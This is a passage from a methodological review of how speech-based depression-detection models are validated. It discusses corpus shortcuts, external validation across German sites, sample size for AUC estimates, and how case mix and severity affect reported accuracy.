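Removing people also leaves less data, which could itself have changed the gap. The third experiment therefore removed about as many people but kept each corpus's original share of cases. The gap barely changed, which rules out the loss of data as the explanation.

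| Data used | People | Gap, eGeMAPS | Gap, WavLM-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 590 | 0.113 | 0.206 |
| Smaller sample, original shares of cases | 455 | 0.102 | 0.209 |
| Smaller sample, equal shares of cases | 454 | −0.032 | 0.023 |

The matched-size control has as many people as the equalized sample but more cases, about 116 compared with about 86. ANDROIDS has only 54 non-cases, so at a 19% share of cases it can keep only about 13 of its 58 cases. Some of the fall in the gap may therefore come from losing most of the ANDROIDS patients. The confidence intervals are also wide. For WavLM-Base, the interval for the gap after equalizing runs from −0.067 to 0.115.

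Together, the experiments are good evidence that the shortcut inflates pooled scores, but the size of the effect is uncertain. With shuffled labels, the gap was 0.060. Equalizing the shares of cases reduced the gap by 0.145 for eGeMAPS and 0.183 for WavLM-Base.

The original gap does not isolate the effect of the shortcut either, because the two tests weighted the training data differently. The pooled test balanced cases and non-cases over the whole group, while the held-out test balanced them within each corpus and gave every corpus equal weight. Only one of the five corpora was in English and one in Italian, so the effect of either language cannot be separated from that of its corpus. Every model was a logistic regression on fixed measurements or embeddings. A network that retrains its encoder might use the shortcut either more or less than these models did.

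### Why the corpus-only AUC must not be subtracted

Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting the corpus-only AUC of 0.697 from a model's pooled AUC to estimate how much is due to real signs of depression. The subtraction gives 0.028 for XLS-R, whose pooled AUC is 0.725, and a negative amount for the other five representations. Their reason is that the corpus-only AUC describes a program that uses the shortcut perfectly and uses nothing else, while a real model may use it partly or not at all. When the labels were shuffled and only the shortcut could help, the gap was 0.060, although perfect use of the shortcut would have raised the AUC by 0.197 above chance.

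Suppose a model detects depression equally well everywhere, and in the two invented corpora it ranks the case above the non-case in 73.8% of pairs, whichever corpora the two people come from. Its pooled AUC would be the same as that of the program that uses only the corpus. Subtracting the program's AUC would leave zero for both, even though only the model would work in a new clinic.

Brain imaging researchers make similar comparisons. *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* (2018) reports that the scanning site alone predicted ADHD with 66.0% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for the brain scans. The small difference raises the suspicion that the scan model relied on the site, but does not prove it. In *A Multi-Atlas Dynamic Connectivity Transformer Fused with 4D Spatiotemporal Modeling* (2026), the site alone predicted autism with an AUC of 0.67. The researchers' model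 scored much higher, and they conclude that it does not merely exploit the site. That conclusion is fair, but part of the model's score could still come from the site.

### What to do instead

The simplest remedy is to calculate the AUC separately within each corpus. Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2017), in *Biomarker Combinations for Diagnosis and Prognosis in Multicenter Studies*, recommend combining these into a center-adjusted AUC:

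center-adjusted AUC = sum over centers of (center's share of all cases × AUC within that center)

The program that recognises only the corpus then scores exactly 0.5, because comparisons between people from different corpora no longer count. The average also corrects the opposite error. If two clinics have the same share of cases but one has a microphone that raises everyone's score, the pooled AUC will be lower than the model's accuracy in either clinic. In the five speech corpora, 39% of the weight would go to ANDROIDS, so the separate AUCs should appear beside the average. The AUCs for the two MPDD cohorts would be very imprecise, because those cohorts have only 10 and 11 cases.

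Reporting results by corpus doesn't show how the model would do on a new one, because it has trained on people from every corpus in the test. Leave-one-corpus-out testing does, and recognising the corpus can't raise the AUC if it is calculated within each held-out corpus. The average can still hide a failure on one corpus. Lu and colleagues tested a text model this way on four corpora and got a mean AUC of 0.769, but the individual AUCs ranged from 0.520 to 0.968. Between 54% and 63% of the recordings in each corpus came from patients, so differences in prevalence probably don't explain the failure.

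Polak and colleagues instead changed the training, weighting people so that every training corpus had the same effective share of cases. With a target of 19%, each case in ANDROIDS would count as 0.37 of a person and each non-case as 1.68. Weighting reduced the gap from 0.113 to 0.052 for eGeMAPS, but only from 0.206 to 0.194 for WavLM-Base. Also giving every corpus equal total weight made no real difference to either. Weighting may have had little effect on WavLM-Base because it supplies 768 numbers per person, more than there were people to train on. A regression with that many inputs can fit most of the training labels whatever their weights.

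Lu and colleagues tried a different weighting, GroupDRO, which concentrates training on whichever corpus the model currently handles worst. The AUC on their hardest held-out corpus was 0.504, no better than without it. Doing well on the worst training corpus evidently did not prepare the model for a new one. Mixing in a second model, built on four measures that had worked across the training corpora, raised the AUC on the hardest corpus from 0.520 to 0.615, though the confidence interval for the gain just includes zero.

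Equalizing the shares of cases worked for both representations that Polak and colleagues tested, but it required excluding 136 of 590 people. They recommend it for investigating the shortcut, not for training a model to use in practice. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the trade-off on a much larger scale in *When More is Less*, using chest X-rays from four hospital collections. They measured accuracy separately for diseased and healthy patients at each of two hospitals and looked at the worst of the four results.

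Adding the second hospital's data to the training set lowered the worst result in 47 of 108 comparisons. In 37 of those 47, the model became more accurate on the patients whom a hospital shortcut would classify correctly and less accurate on the others, so merging had harmed the model itself. Equalizing the share of diseased patients between the hospitals improved the worst result in 45 of the 47, but only 33 of those models beat one trained on a single hospital. Where merging had already helped, equalizing lowered the worst result in 26 of 61 comparisons, probably because it discarded data.

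The developer of a speech model should therefore compare training on the merged corpora with training on each corpus alone, and test both on corpora not used to train either. As in nested cross-validation, the held-out data must not be used to choose features or settings. Even then, each round of leave-one-corpus-out testing trains a different model. If the developer finally trains on all five corpora to get the best product, no corpus is left to test it on.

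## Running the unchanged model on a cohort from elsewhere

Unlike leave-one-corpus-out testing, external validation tests a single finished model on people from a source not used to build it. The model must be frozen, meaning nobody may retrain it, recalibrate it or choose a new cut-off for the new data.

### Five designs

External tests differ in how much of the original protocol they change.

| Design | What changes | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
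|---|---|---|---|
| A later sample from the same site | The people and the date | The model did not simply fit the people in the training set | Other clinics, equipment and kinds of patient |
| A second site with the same task | Also the staff, rooms, equipment and local population | The model works in more than one place that follows the protocol | Other speaking tasks and outcome instruments |
| A different corpus | Often the task, language and label as well | The model uses something that is not tied to one protocol | The reason for any failure |
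| Transfer in both directions between two corpora | The same, with each corpus used once for training | Both corpora contain a pattern that works in the other | Any third setting |
| A prospective study | The model rates new patients before anyone knows their diagnosis | The model works in the service that will use it | Whether patients benefit |

Lee and colleagues used something close to the first design when they tested their DAIC-WOZ model on 86 interviews from the newer series. For most developers, testing at a second site with the same task is the best next step, because a failure there has fewer possible explanations than a failure on a different corpus.

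Testing transfer in both directions can help a little to explain why a model fails on a new corpus. If a model trained on corpus A works on corpus B but a model trained on B fails on A, the difference between the corpora cannot be the whole explanation, because it is the same in both directions. Corpus B may have been too small to learn from, or its speakers too similar to one another.

In a prospective study, the researchers store the model's ratings before anyone makes a diagnosis, so they cannot adjust the model to fit the diagnoses. They also have to handle patients who barely speak, recordings that fail and people who refuse. Published corpora leave out most of these cases.

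### What to fix before the test

Any choice that the evaluator leaves open until the new data arrive can end up tuned to those data. The evaluator should therefore write down the following before looking at the labels:

- the model's weights and the version of every program it depends on, including the speech recognizer
- the preparation of the audio, such as the sampling rate, the method for finding speech and the averages for rescaling each measurement
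- the rule for combining the scores of short segments into one score per person, and the cut-off
- the outcome instrument and the score at which a person counts as a case
- the reasons for excluding a recording, such as too little speech
- the main measure of accuracy, the sample size and a simple baseline for comparison

An evaluator can easily adapt the model to the new site by mistake when rescaling recordings. Suppose a microphone there makes every voice sound brighter. If the software rescales the new recordings by their own average, it removes that difference, and the model may work well. But this uses a batch of recordings that a clinic would not have when its first patient arrived. Rescaling this way may be sensible in practice, but it doesn't test the unchanged model, so its results should be reported separately.

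### How often researchers do it

Two scoping reviews from autumn 2026 report very different rates of external validation. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues found it in 12 of 37 evaluations (32%). In nine of these, researchers transferred a fixed model to a second corpus. Only three applied a model specified in advance to an independent clinical group recruited for a new study. Uy and colleagues found independent or cross-dataset validation in 2 of 68 studies (3%), while 60 used only cross-validation or resampling within one dataset.

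The two reviews cover different literatures. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues searched IEEE Xplore, an engineering database, and accepted only classifiers with at least 50 participants and a clinician's label. Uy and colleagues did not search an engineering database and acknowledge that they may have missed technical papers, where most cross-corpus experiments appear. They also counted studies, whereas Muntean-Codrea and colleagues counted each dataset separately. In both reviews, most researchers had tested their models only on data from the original collection.

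The word "prospective" can also mislead. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues counted 14 evaluations with prospectively collected data, meaning researchers planned the recordings and assessments as part of one study, but none of the 37 evaluations tested a model prospectively.

### From Aachen to Oldenburg

Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026) used the second design in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*. The team came from the German speech-analysis company ki:elements and several universities and clinics. In an earlier paper, *Voice of depression* (2024), they studied 44 patients with major depressive disorder and 52 healthy controls in Aachen. A model with ten speech measures separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.93.

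For the new test, 20 patients and 19 controls in Oldenburg did the same task. A recorded voice on a tablet asked them to talk for a minute about a positive event in their lives and for another minute about a negative one. The team trained new models on the Aachen data, using 20 speech measures, and applied these models, rather than the ten-feature model, to the people in Oldenburg.

| Information given to the model | AUC in Oldenburg (95% CI) | Patients flagged, of 20 | Controls flagged, of 19 |
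|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and years of education | 0.672 (0.500–0.843) | 13 | 5 |
| Speech | 0.633 (0.519–0.750) | 19 | 13 |
| Speech, adjusted for age and education | 0.588 (0.433–0.742) | 13 | 9 |
| BDI-II | 0.820 (0.668–0.940) | 11 | 0 |
| BDI-II and speech | 0.825 (0.667–0.954) | 14 | 3 |

Speech distinguished patients from controls no better than three facts from a registration form did. Education probably explains most of the accuracy of those facts, because it was the only one that differed significantly between the two groups. Patients had about 1.7 fewer years of education than controls in Aachen and 2.1 fewer in Oldenburg. That difference depends on who volunteered as a control, so the predictions of a model that uses it partly reflect recruitment.

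The BDI-II alone and the BDI-II combined with speech each classified 30 of the 39 people correctly. The combined model found three more patients than the BDI-II alone, but it also flagged three healthy people. Menne and colleagues argue that adding speech gives a better balance between sensitivity and specificity, but a lower cut-off on the questionnaire might have had the same effect without a recording.

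Even 0.633 may be too high. The team tried five types of model for each set of inputs and reported the one with the highest AUC. They state that they did not use the Oldenburg data to choose features or tune the models, but they don't say whether they compared the five types on the Aachen data or the Oldenburg data. If they used the Oldenburg data, the published figure is the best of five results on 39 people.

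### Measures that changed direction

The recordings may explain why the speech model flagged 13 of the 19 healthy people. The table gives each group's average on several measures.

| Measure | Aachen controls | Aachen patients | Oldenburg controls | Oldenburg patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shimmer, negative story | 12.7 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 14.7 |
| Jitter, negative story | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.75 | 1.56 |
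| First spectral coefficient, positive story | 85.2 | 101.8 | 104.9 | 102.1 |
| First spectral coefficient, negative story | 86.3 | 99.4 | 102.9 | 99.7 |

Patients in Aachen had more shimmer than controls, as expected from the literature on depression, but patients in Oldenburg had less. Jitter reversed in the same way. A model that learned from the Aachen data to associate a rough, unsteady voice with depression would therefore tend to classify healthy people in Oldenburg as depressed.

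The first spectral coefficient, which reflects the balance between low and high frequencies, has the same problem. For the positive story, patients and controls in Aachen differed by 16.6 points on average, but the controls in Aachen and Oldenburg differed by 19.7. If the values follow a bell curve, a program that used only this coefficient, with its cut-off halfway between the two Aachen averages, would flag about 73% of patients and 22% of controls in Aachen. In Oldenburg it would flag about 82% of patients and 86% of controls.

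Menne and colleagues nevertheless conclude that spectral measures are among the most robust signs of depression, and that only shimmer and jitter depend on the site. Their own analysis contradicts this for the first coefficient, because the difference between patients and controls changed significantly between the sites. The coefficient looked robust in a separate analysis that estimated one average difference for both sites. Since 96 of the 135 people came from Aachen, a large difference there outweighed a small one in the opposite direction in Oldenburg. The evidence is better for the third coefficient. It was higher in patients overall, and the difference did not change significantly between the sites, though the 39 people from Oldenburg are too few to rule out a change.

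The researchers also count longer pauses among the robust signs. During the negative story, patients paused for a total of 47 seconds and controls for 17, but the patients' stories were also much longer, at 81 seconds compared with 31. Pauses took up about 58% of the average patient's recording and 56% of the average control's. The difference that carried over between sites may therefore be mostly that patients told longer stories, and even that is unusual, since Uy and colleagues found that depressed people generally say less.

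Reversals like these do not always happen. *Unraveling the associations between voice pitch and major depressive disorder* found 16 measures of pitch that differed between Chinese women with recurrent depression and healthy women, and all 16 differed again in an independent cohort. Studying only women with one kind of depression removed some differences that could have confounded the comparison. Replicating an association is also easier than getting a fixed model to classify new people correctly.

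### What else differed between the two sites

Menne and colleagues attribute the reversal of shimmer and jitter to recording conditions. Aachen used an Apple iPad Pro and Oldenburg a Samsung Galaxy Tab S7, and neither site fixed the distance from mouth to microphone. Equipment may well be part of the explanation, but a different microphone would normally shift patients and controls by similar amounts. Controls had much more shimmer in Oldenburg than in Aachen, while patients' averages were almost identical at the two sites. Jitter was higher in Oldenburg in both groups, by 0.59 among controls but only 0.16 among patients.

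Age is another possible explanation. In Aachen, both controls and patients were 26 years old on average, while in Oldenburg the controls were 42 and the patients 38. The researchers adjusted for age, but a statistical adjustment cannot reliably separate the effect of age from that of the site when one site has mostly young people and the other mostly older ones.

The patients also differed in severity and medication. Their average BDI-II score was 26 in Aachen and 16 in Oldenburg, and milder depression is harder to detect. About two-thirds of the Aachen patients were taking antidepressants, compared with just over a quarter in Oldenburg. The researchers found no significant difference in speech between medicated and unmedicated patients at either site, but the medicated group in Oldenburg had only about six people.

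The sessions also differed: people in Aachen told their stories at the end of a session that included psychological tests and two tasks inside an MRI scanner, while those in Oldenburg had no scan but did several other speech tasks. Fatigue could have affected the voices in Aachen, perhaps more in patients than in controls. Telling these explanations apart would require recording the same people on both tablets, or matching the two sites for age and severity.

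### How uncertain a test on 39 people is

In the table of results, the speech model's AUC is exactly the average of its sensitivity and specificity, a figure known as balanced accuracy. This happens when a classifier outputs only yes or no, as this one, a decision tree, apparently did. There are 20 × 19 = 380 pairs of one patient and one control:

- In 114 pairs, the model flagged the patient and not the control, so it ranked them correctly.
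- In 13 pairs, it flagged the control and not the patient, so it ranked them wrongly.
- In 253 pairs, it gave both people the same answer, which counts as half a correct ranking.

The AUC is (114 + 126.5) ÷ 380, or 0.633, which is also the average of the sensitivity (0.950) and the specificity (0.316). Because two-thirds of the pairs are ties, this AUC measures the performance of a single decision rule, not how well a graded score might have ranked people.

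The uncertainty follows from the same two proportions. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n people is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), so the standard error of the average of the two is:

½ × √(0.950 × 0.050 ÷ 20 + 0.316 × 0.684 ÷ 19) = 0.059

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.115 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.518 to 0.748. Menne and colleagues got almost the same interval, 0.519 to 0.750, by resampling their participants 1,000 times. The true value could be barely above chance or high enough to be interesting. The interval accounts only for chance in which people took part, not for the possibility that a third clinic might differ from both Aachen and Oldenburg.

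The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. To reduce it from 0.115 to 0.05, a study would need (0.115 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 5.3 times as many people, or about 105 patients and 100 controls.

A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 cases and 100 non-cases for estimating an AUC, and 200 of each for a curve that compares predicted with observed probabilities. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work recommending these minimums in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*. The median sample in Muntean-Codrea and colleagues' review was 118 people, so most of those evaluations would fall short of even the smaller minimum of 200 people.

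Riley and colleagues treat such rules only as a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and the setting. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for several measures and suggests a confidence interval no wider than 0.1, or 0.05 on each side. Applied to the Oldenburg results, with equal numbers of patients and controls for the graded score, the formulas give very different sample sizes.

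| Quantity to estimate within 0.05 | People needed |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 0.950 | About 75 patients |
| Specificity of 0.316 | About 330 controls |
| AUC of 0.633 from a graded score | About 235 patients and 235 controls |

A graded score needs more people than the yes/no decision tree did, because the tree flagged nearly every patient and so its sensitivity had little room to vary. With only 100 patients and 100 controls, the margin for a graded score with this AUC would be about 0.08.

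Checking calibration takes even more data than estimating the AUC. The calibration slope is 1 when a model's predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. *External validation of clinical prediction models* simulated tests of a model for blood clots in the leg. With 461 people, about 100 of them cases, the confidence interval was 0.09 wide on average for the AUC but 0.46 wide for the slope. Doubling the sample narrowed the slope's interval only to 0.33. Riley and colleagues also simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated Covid-19 model on 100 patients at a time. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across samples.

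These calculations require the evaluator to guess the share of cases, the likely AUC and the spread of the scores. Guesses taken from the original study can be wrong, as an AUC of 0.93 from one site would have been for Oldenburg. It is safer to repeat the calculation with lower values and recruit enough people for the least favorable plausible case. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) also covers the calculation for showing that a model's performance differs from a target, such as an AUC of 0.75.

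### Two near-perfect models on other corpora

Ishikawa and Duke applied the third design to the two published models that had scored about 0.95 on their own corpora. One uses Chinese interview transcripts and had an AUC of about 0.98 on CMDC. It embeds each question and answer, rates the embedding with a logistic regression and averages each person's ratings. The other combines sound and words and was developed on the Italian corpus ANDROIDS.

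They then ran both models on other corpora without using any labels from them, and kept the cut-off at 0.5. They fixed one problem in the Chinese model by splitting very long answers that the software would otherwise have cut short. For PDCH, they reported results at three HAMD-17 cut-offs so they could not be accused of picking the most favorable one.

| Model | Tested on | People | AUC | Macro-F1 |
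|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC, text | MODMA | 36 | 0.672 | 0.265 |
| CMDC, text | PDCH, HAMD-17 of 8 or more | 62 | 0.564 | 0.127 |
| CMDC, text | PDCH, 17 or more | 62 | 0.442 | 0.361 |
| CMDC, text | PDCH, 24 or more | 62 | 0.422 | 0.446 |
| CMDC, text | E-DAIC | 275 | 0.579 | 0.238 |
| ANDROIDS, sound | CMDC | 78 | 0.768 | 0.647 |
| ANDROIDS, sound | PDCH | 62 | 0.625 | 0.472 |
| ANDROIDS, sound | MODMA | 36 | 0.482 | 0.390 |
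| ANDROIDS, sound | E-DAIC | 275 | 0.518 | 0.250 |
| ANDROIDS, text | CMDC | 78 | 0.288 | 0.400 |

MODMA and PDCH are the fairest tests of the Chinese model, because they are also in Chinese. The Italian text model was unlikely to work on Chinese or English transcripts, and nobody would use it that way. The Italian sound model transferred best, with an AUC of 0.768 on Chinese interviews. But it was close to chance on MODMA, another Chinese corpus, so language alone does not explain where it works.

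A frozen model may no longer rank cases above non-cases, in which case no cut-off will help, or its scores may all have become too high or too low for the old cut-off. Only the first failure lowers the AUC, but either can lower macro-F1, so reporting both measures helps an evaluator tell the failures apart.

On MODMA, the Chinese model had an AUC of 0.672, which suggests it could still rank people to some extent. But it apparently scored everyone on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off. Its macro-F1 of 0.265 is what it would get by giving all 36 people the same label, if 13 of them really had that label. The text part of the Italian model and its combination of sound and text also scored exactly 0.265 on MODMA, which makes this explanation more likely.

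Moving the cut-off might help in that case, but it is uncertain how well the model ranks people. The 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.672 on 36 people runs from about 0.49 to 0.86, using the formula in Whittle and colleagues. Ishikawa and Duke give no intervals for these tests and say their comparison of AUC and macro-F1 on the small corpora is only descriptive.

The PDCH results show that macro-F1 can be misleading on its own. The score rises from 0.127 to 0.446 as the definition of a case becomes stricter. The scores at all three severity cut-offs match those of a program that calls all 62 people healthy, if 9, 35 and 50 of them fall below the respective cut-offs. On that reading, the model called everyone healthy each time, and more of those labels became correct because fewer people counted as depressed. Meanwhile the AUC fell from 0.564 to 0.422, so the ranking was poor under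 every definition.

On E-DAIC, the same model seems to have made the opposite mistake and labelled all 275 people as depressed. Its macro-F1 was 0.238, which is the score that labelling everyone as depressed would give.

The Italian text model's AUC of 0.288 on CMDC is well below chance, so it usually ranked healthy people above depressed ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.712. An evaluator who reversed them after seeing this result would be using the CMDC labels to repair the model, and would need another corpus to test the repaired version.

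The evaluator can identify the kind of failure by first checking whether the confidence interval for the AUC is clearly above 0.5, then comparing the share of people the model flags with the share who are cases. A good AUC with a large gap between these shares indicates a misplaced cut-off. The evaluator can also report the best macro-F1 that any cut-off would have achieved on the new data, but only as an upper limit, because no one could have known that cut-off in advance.

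### A clinical model that held up in nine samples

Psychiatric prediction models sometimes do better than this in new places. In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) studied 3,021 people in ten European samples, mostly from Germany. They started with 76 variables for each of 366 inpatients in Münster and kept the five that best predicted the severity of depression: overall functioning, extraversion, neuroticism, emotional abuse in childhood and bodily complaints. They tested the resulting model on the other nine samples.

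The correlation between predicted and actual severity was 0.60 across all nine samples, ranging from 0.48 in a general population sample to 0.73 among other inpatients at the same hospital in Münster. The model with all 76 variables had reached 0.57 in cross-validation on the original patients, so accuracy did not fall on average. The samples included inpatients, outpatients, people with a first episode and people with persistent depression, so differences between patients do not by themselves prevent prediction.

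The result contrasts less with speech than it first appears to. Some of the five variables are very close to depression itself, since severely depressed people usually function poorly and report more bodily complaints. Several samples also lacked some of the variables, and the researchers filled the gaps with the median from the original patients. The general population sample had data on only two of the five. One group of outpatients had data only on bodily complaints, so the correlation of 0.50 in that group is the correlation between depression and a bodily complaints score, which comes from a symptom checklist and needs no prediction model.

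The model also did worse after treatment. In the five samples with a second assessment, the overall correlation was 0.50, and in one of them it was only 0.20. Because the samples used different questionnaires, Richter and colleagues converted every score to a percentage of the maximum. They report correlations, which would stay the same if the model overestimated everyone's severity by 20 points. Like an AUC, these correlations are evidence that the model ranks people roughly correctly, but a clinic would still have to check whether the predicted scores are correct.

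## Severity: why one model looks strong in one clinic and weak in another

The patients in Oldenburg were less depressed than those in Aachen, so the Oldenburg test would probably have been harder even with identical tablets. Accuracy depends on the case mix, the range of severity and diagnoses among the people tested, including those who count as non-cases. A severely ill inpatient is fairly easy to tell from a healthy volunteer, but a mildly depressed patient is much harder to tell from someone who is unhappy, sleeps badly and scores just below the cut-off.

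### The spectrum effect

Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that most illnesses lie on a continuum with health, but a diagnosis divides people at one point. An imperfect test mostly misclassifies people near that point, so its accuracy depends on how many of them are in the sample. For example, a pregnancy test would look better in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either well into pregnancy or not pregnant at all, than in the general population, where some are in their first weeks.

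Suppose a depression model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. Healthy volunteers average 0, mild cases 0.5 and severe cases 1.5. The AUC for two such groups is:

AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here d is the distance between the two averages, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The same model has an AUC of Φ(1.06), or 0.86, when it separates severe cases from healthy volunteers, and Φ(0.35), or 0.64, when it separates mild cases from them. If half of the cases are severe and half mild, the AUC is the average of the two, 0.75.

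The non-cases matter too. The second column below replaces the healthy volunteers with distressed people who fall short of a diagnosis and average 0.25.

| Cases | AUC against healthy volunteers | AUC against distressed non-cases |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Half severe, half mild | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Mild | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Sensitivity and specificity change as well. At a cut-off of 1, this model flags 69% of severe cases but only 31% of mild ones. It correctly classifies 84% of healthy volunteers and 77% of distressed non-cases as negative. A clinic therefore can't take sensitivity and specificity from a published study and adjust only for its own prevalence.

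Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary test for bacterial infection. In a study that compares hospital patients with people from an orthopedic clinic, its sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In a general population where 10% have the infection, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. A family doctor who relied on the first study would think a positive result meant a 78% chance of infection, when the true figure was 50%.

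There are signs of the same effect in speech. *ParaCalib* (2026) reports that the non-cases its depression model repeatedly flagged by mistake had an average PHQ-8 score of 6.4, compared with 2.6 for those the model reliably classified correctly. Many of the people wrongly flagged evidently had mild symptoms.

*Method Matters* reports a more direct comparison at a pain clinic. Among all the patients, a voice model was at most two percentage points more accurate than a program that ignored the voice. The researchers then kept only the 52 women who had rated themselves at the very bottom or near the top of a distress scale, and the model was right 65% of the time, 15 points above chance. But the smaller group also had no men, and the researchers suspect that differences between male and female voices had hidden the signs of depression in the full sample. The 65% is also the best result from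 several decision rules. The women's own distress rating was right 86% of the time, but that figure is inflated too, because the researchers had used the rating to select them.

### When a correlation comes from the gap between groups

Severity estimates have a similar problem. Imagine equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers who average 20 and 4 points on a questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group. A model rates patients 1.5 standard deviations higher than volunteers, but within each group its ratings have nothing to do with the questionnaire score. If a and b are the gaps between the groups in the questionnaire scores and the ratings, measured in within-group standard deviations, the correlation over everyone is:

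r = (ab ÷ 4) ÷ √((1 + a² ÷ 4)(1 + b² ÷ 4))

With a = 3.2 and b = 1.5, the correlation is 0.51. A reader would take that as evidence that the model measures severity, although it cannot distinguish a patient with 15 points from one with 25. Menne and colleagues report absolute correlations of 0.25 to 0.37 between speech measures and BDI-II scores across patients and controls combined. They adjusted for site but not for patient status, so some of each correlation may come from the difference between the two groups.

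A low correlation can be misleading in the other direction, because of range restriction. When everyone in a sample has a similar score, even a useful model will have trouble ranking them. If the model's errors stay the same but the spread of true scores shrinks to a fraction k of what it was, a correlation of r becomes:

r′ = kr ÷ √(1 − r² + k²r²)

Halving the spread of severity scores lowers a correlation of 0.60 to 0.35. An evaluator who finds a lower correlation among patients should therefore compare the two groups' standard deviations before concluding that the model has failed.

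*Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech* (Emden, Richter and colleagues, 2026), a large German study, allows this comparison. The researchers collected 3,151 voice diaries from 284 people, 128 of whom had current or past major depression. Once a week, a phone app asked participants how they had felt in the past week, and they spoke for one to three minutes. The researchers used the diaries to predict scores on the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), and no person's diaries appeared in both the training and test data.

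| People | Model | Average error, points | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Always predicts the average | 6.24 | −0.01 |
| Everyone | Best sound-only model | 5.54 | 0.06 |
| Everyone | Best single text model | 4.65 | 0.34 |
| Everyone | Two text models combined | 4.37 | 0.41 |
| Patients only | Best single text model | 6.74 | 0.20 |

The average BDI score was 12.1 in the patients' diaries and 3.5 in the controls'. Based on these averages and the number of diaries in each group, a program given only each speaker's group would reach an R² of about 0.28. The text models could not have gained all of that, since the best separated patients from controls with an AUC of only 0.77. Still, much of their apparent accuracy could have come from telling patients from controls.

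The patients' scores were more spread out than the whole group's (standard deviation 9.4 points versus 8.0), so range restriction doesn't explain the lower R² among patients. Part of the reason may be that Emden and colleagues trained the patient models only on patients, which left less training data.

The R² of 0.20 suggests that the words carry some information about severity among patients, but not much. Using them reduces the root mean squared error from about 9.4 points to about 8.4. The average error is larger among patients (6.74 points) than for everyone (4.37) partly because patients' scores vary more, so the two errors should not be compared directly.

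In Emden and colleagues' analysis of their best single text model, the true score for 95% of diaries was between about 12 points below the prediction and 13 above it. A prediction of 14, the lowest score for mild depression, would therefore be compatible with a true score anywhere from 2 (minimal) to 27 (moderate). This is less encouraging than their statement that predictions typically fall within one severity band. The errors also grew with severity, and the model tended to underestimate the most depressed people.

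### Tests without healthy volunteers

Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder*, made the harder comparison. They used 550 telephone interviews with 267 people from ten German inpatient clinics, recorded during treatment and up to a year afterwards. Everyone had major depression when they joined or had had it in the previous six months, so the non-cases were former patients, some of whom still had symptoms. A structured diagnostic interview found current depression at 28% of the assessments.

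| Method | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, without words | 66% | 70% | 62% |
| Hamilton scale | 73% | 83% | 62% |
| QIDS-C, another clinician-rated scale | 74% | 87% | 61% |
| PHQ-9 | 73% | 66% | 80% |

The voice model was better than chance but worse than a five-minute questionnaire. Adding it to models trained on the answers to the three scales raised their accuracy by at most one point. In a group of 100 former patients of whom 30 had relapsed, the voice model would miss nine relapses and raise about 27 false alarms, while the PHQ-9 would miss ten and raise 14. Bauer and colleagues report 21 false alarms for the voice model, but that doesn't match the 62% specificity they give.

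Bauer and colleagues also compared their result with earlier work. Across all published studies, the best balanced accuracies ranged from 67% to 91%, but in patients during or after treatment they ranged only from 67% to 77%. The spectrum effect would produce this difference, but the studies of patients had only 8 to 35 people each and also differed in their recordings and methods. Telephone sound may also have lowered the accuracy of Bauer and colleagues' own model.

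A newer study had better results without recruiting healthy controls. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, analyzed 2,007 calls between members of an American health plan and their case managers. They removed the PHQ-9 questions from the calls, then ran a model that used words and sound. On 671 calls whose scores the developers could not see, the model's AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.83 across four PHQ-8 cut-offs for defining a case.

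The members' average PHQ-8 score was 10.9, so many were close to the usual cut-off of 10. The AUCs are impressive for such a group. The severity estimates were off by 4.06 points on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, guessing the average score for everyone would be off by about 4.8 points on average.

One reason for caution is that the text part of the model read both sides of the call. A case manager who had just heard the PHQ-9 answers may have responded to them later in the conversation, which would give the model a clue that the redaction did not remove. Another is that staff of Ellipsis Health, which makes the model, ran the test. The difference from Bauer and colleagues' 66% may come from the model's use of words, the much larger training set, the questionnaire label or the wider range of severity, and the two studies cannot show which.

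Min, Yeum and colleagues studied 92 outpatients with bipolar disorder in Seoul (*Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, 2025). Their model used words and sound to separate moderate or severe depression from milder or no depression, with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.54 for age and sex alone. At the first visit, the two groups averaged 20.6 and 13.0 on the Hamilton scale, so the comparison was between more and less depressed patients. This suggests that speech can still rank people when the sample includes no healthy volunteers.

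### Ranking different people and tracking one person

A clinic may want to know which of its patients are most depressed, or whether one patient is getting worse. A model can be good at the first task and useless for the second. For example, it may correctly rate a woman as more depressed than average because she speaks slowly, but if she has always spoken slowly, its rating may not change when she recovers.

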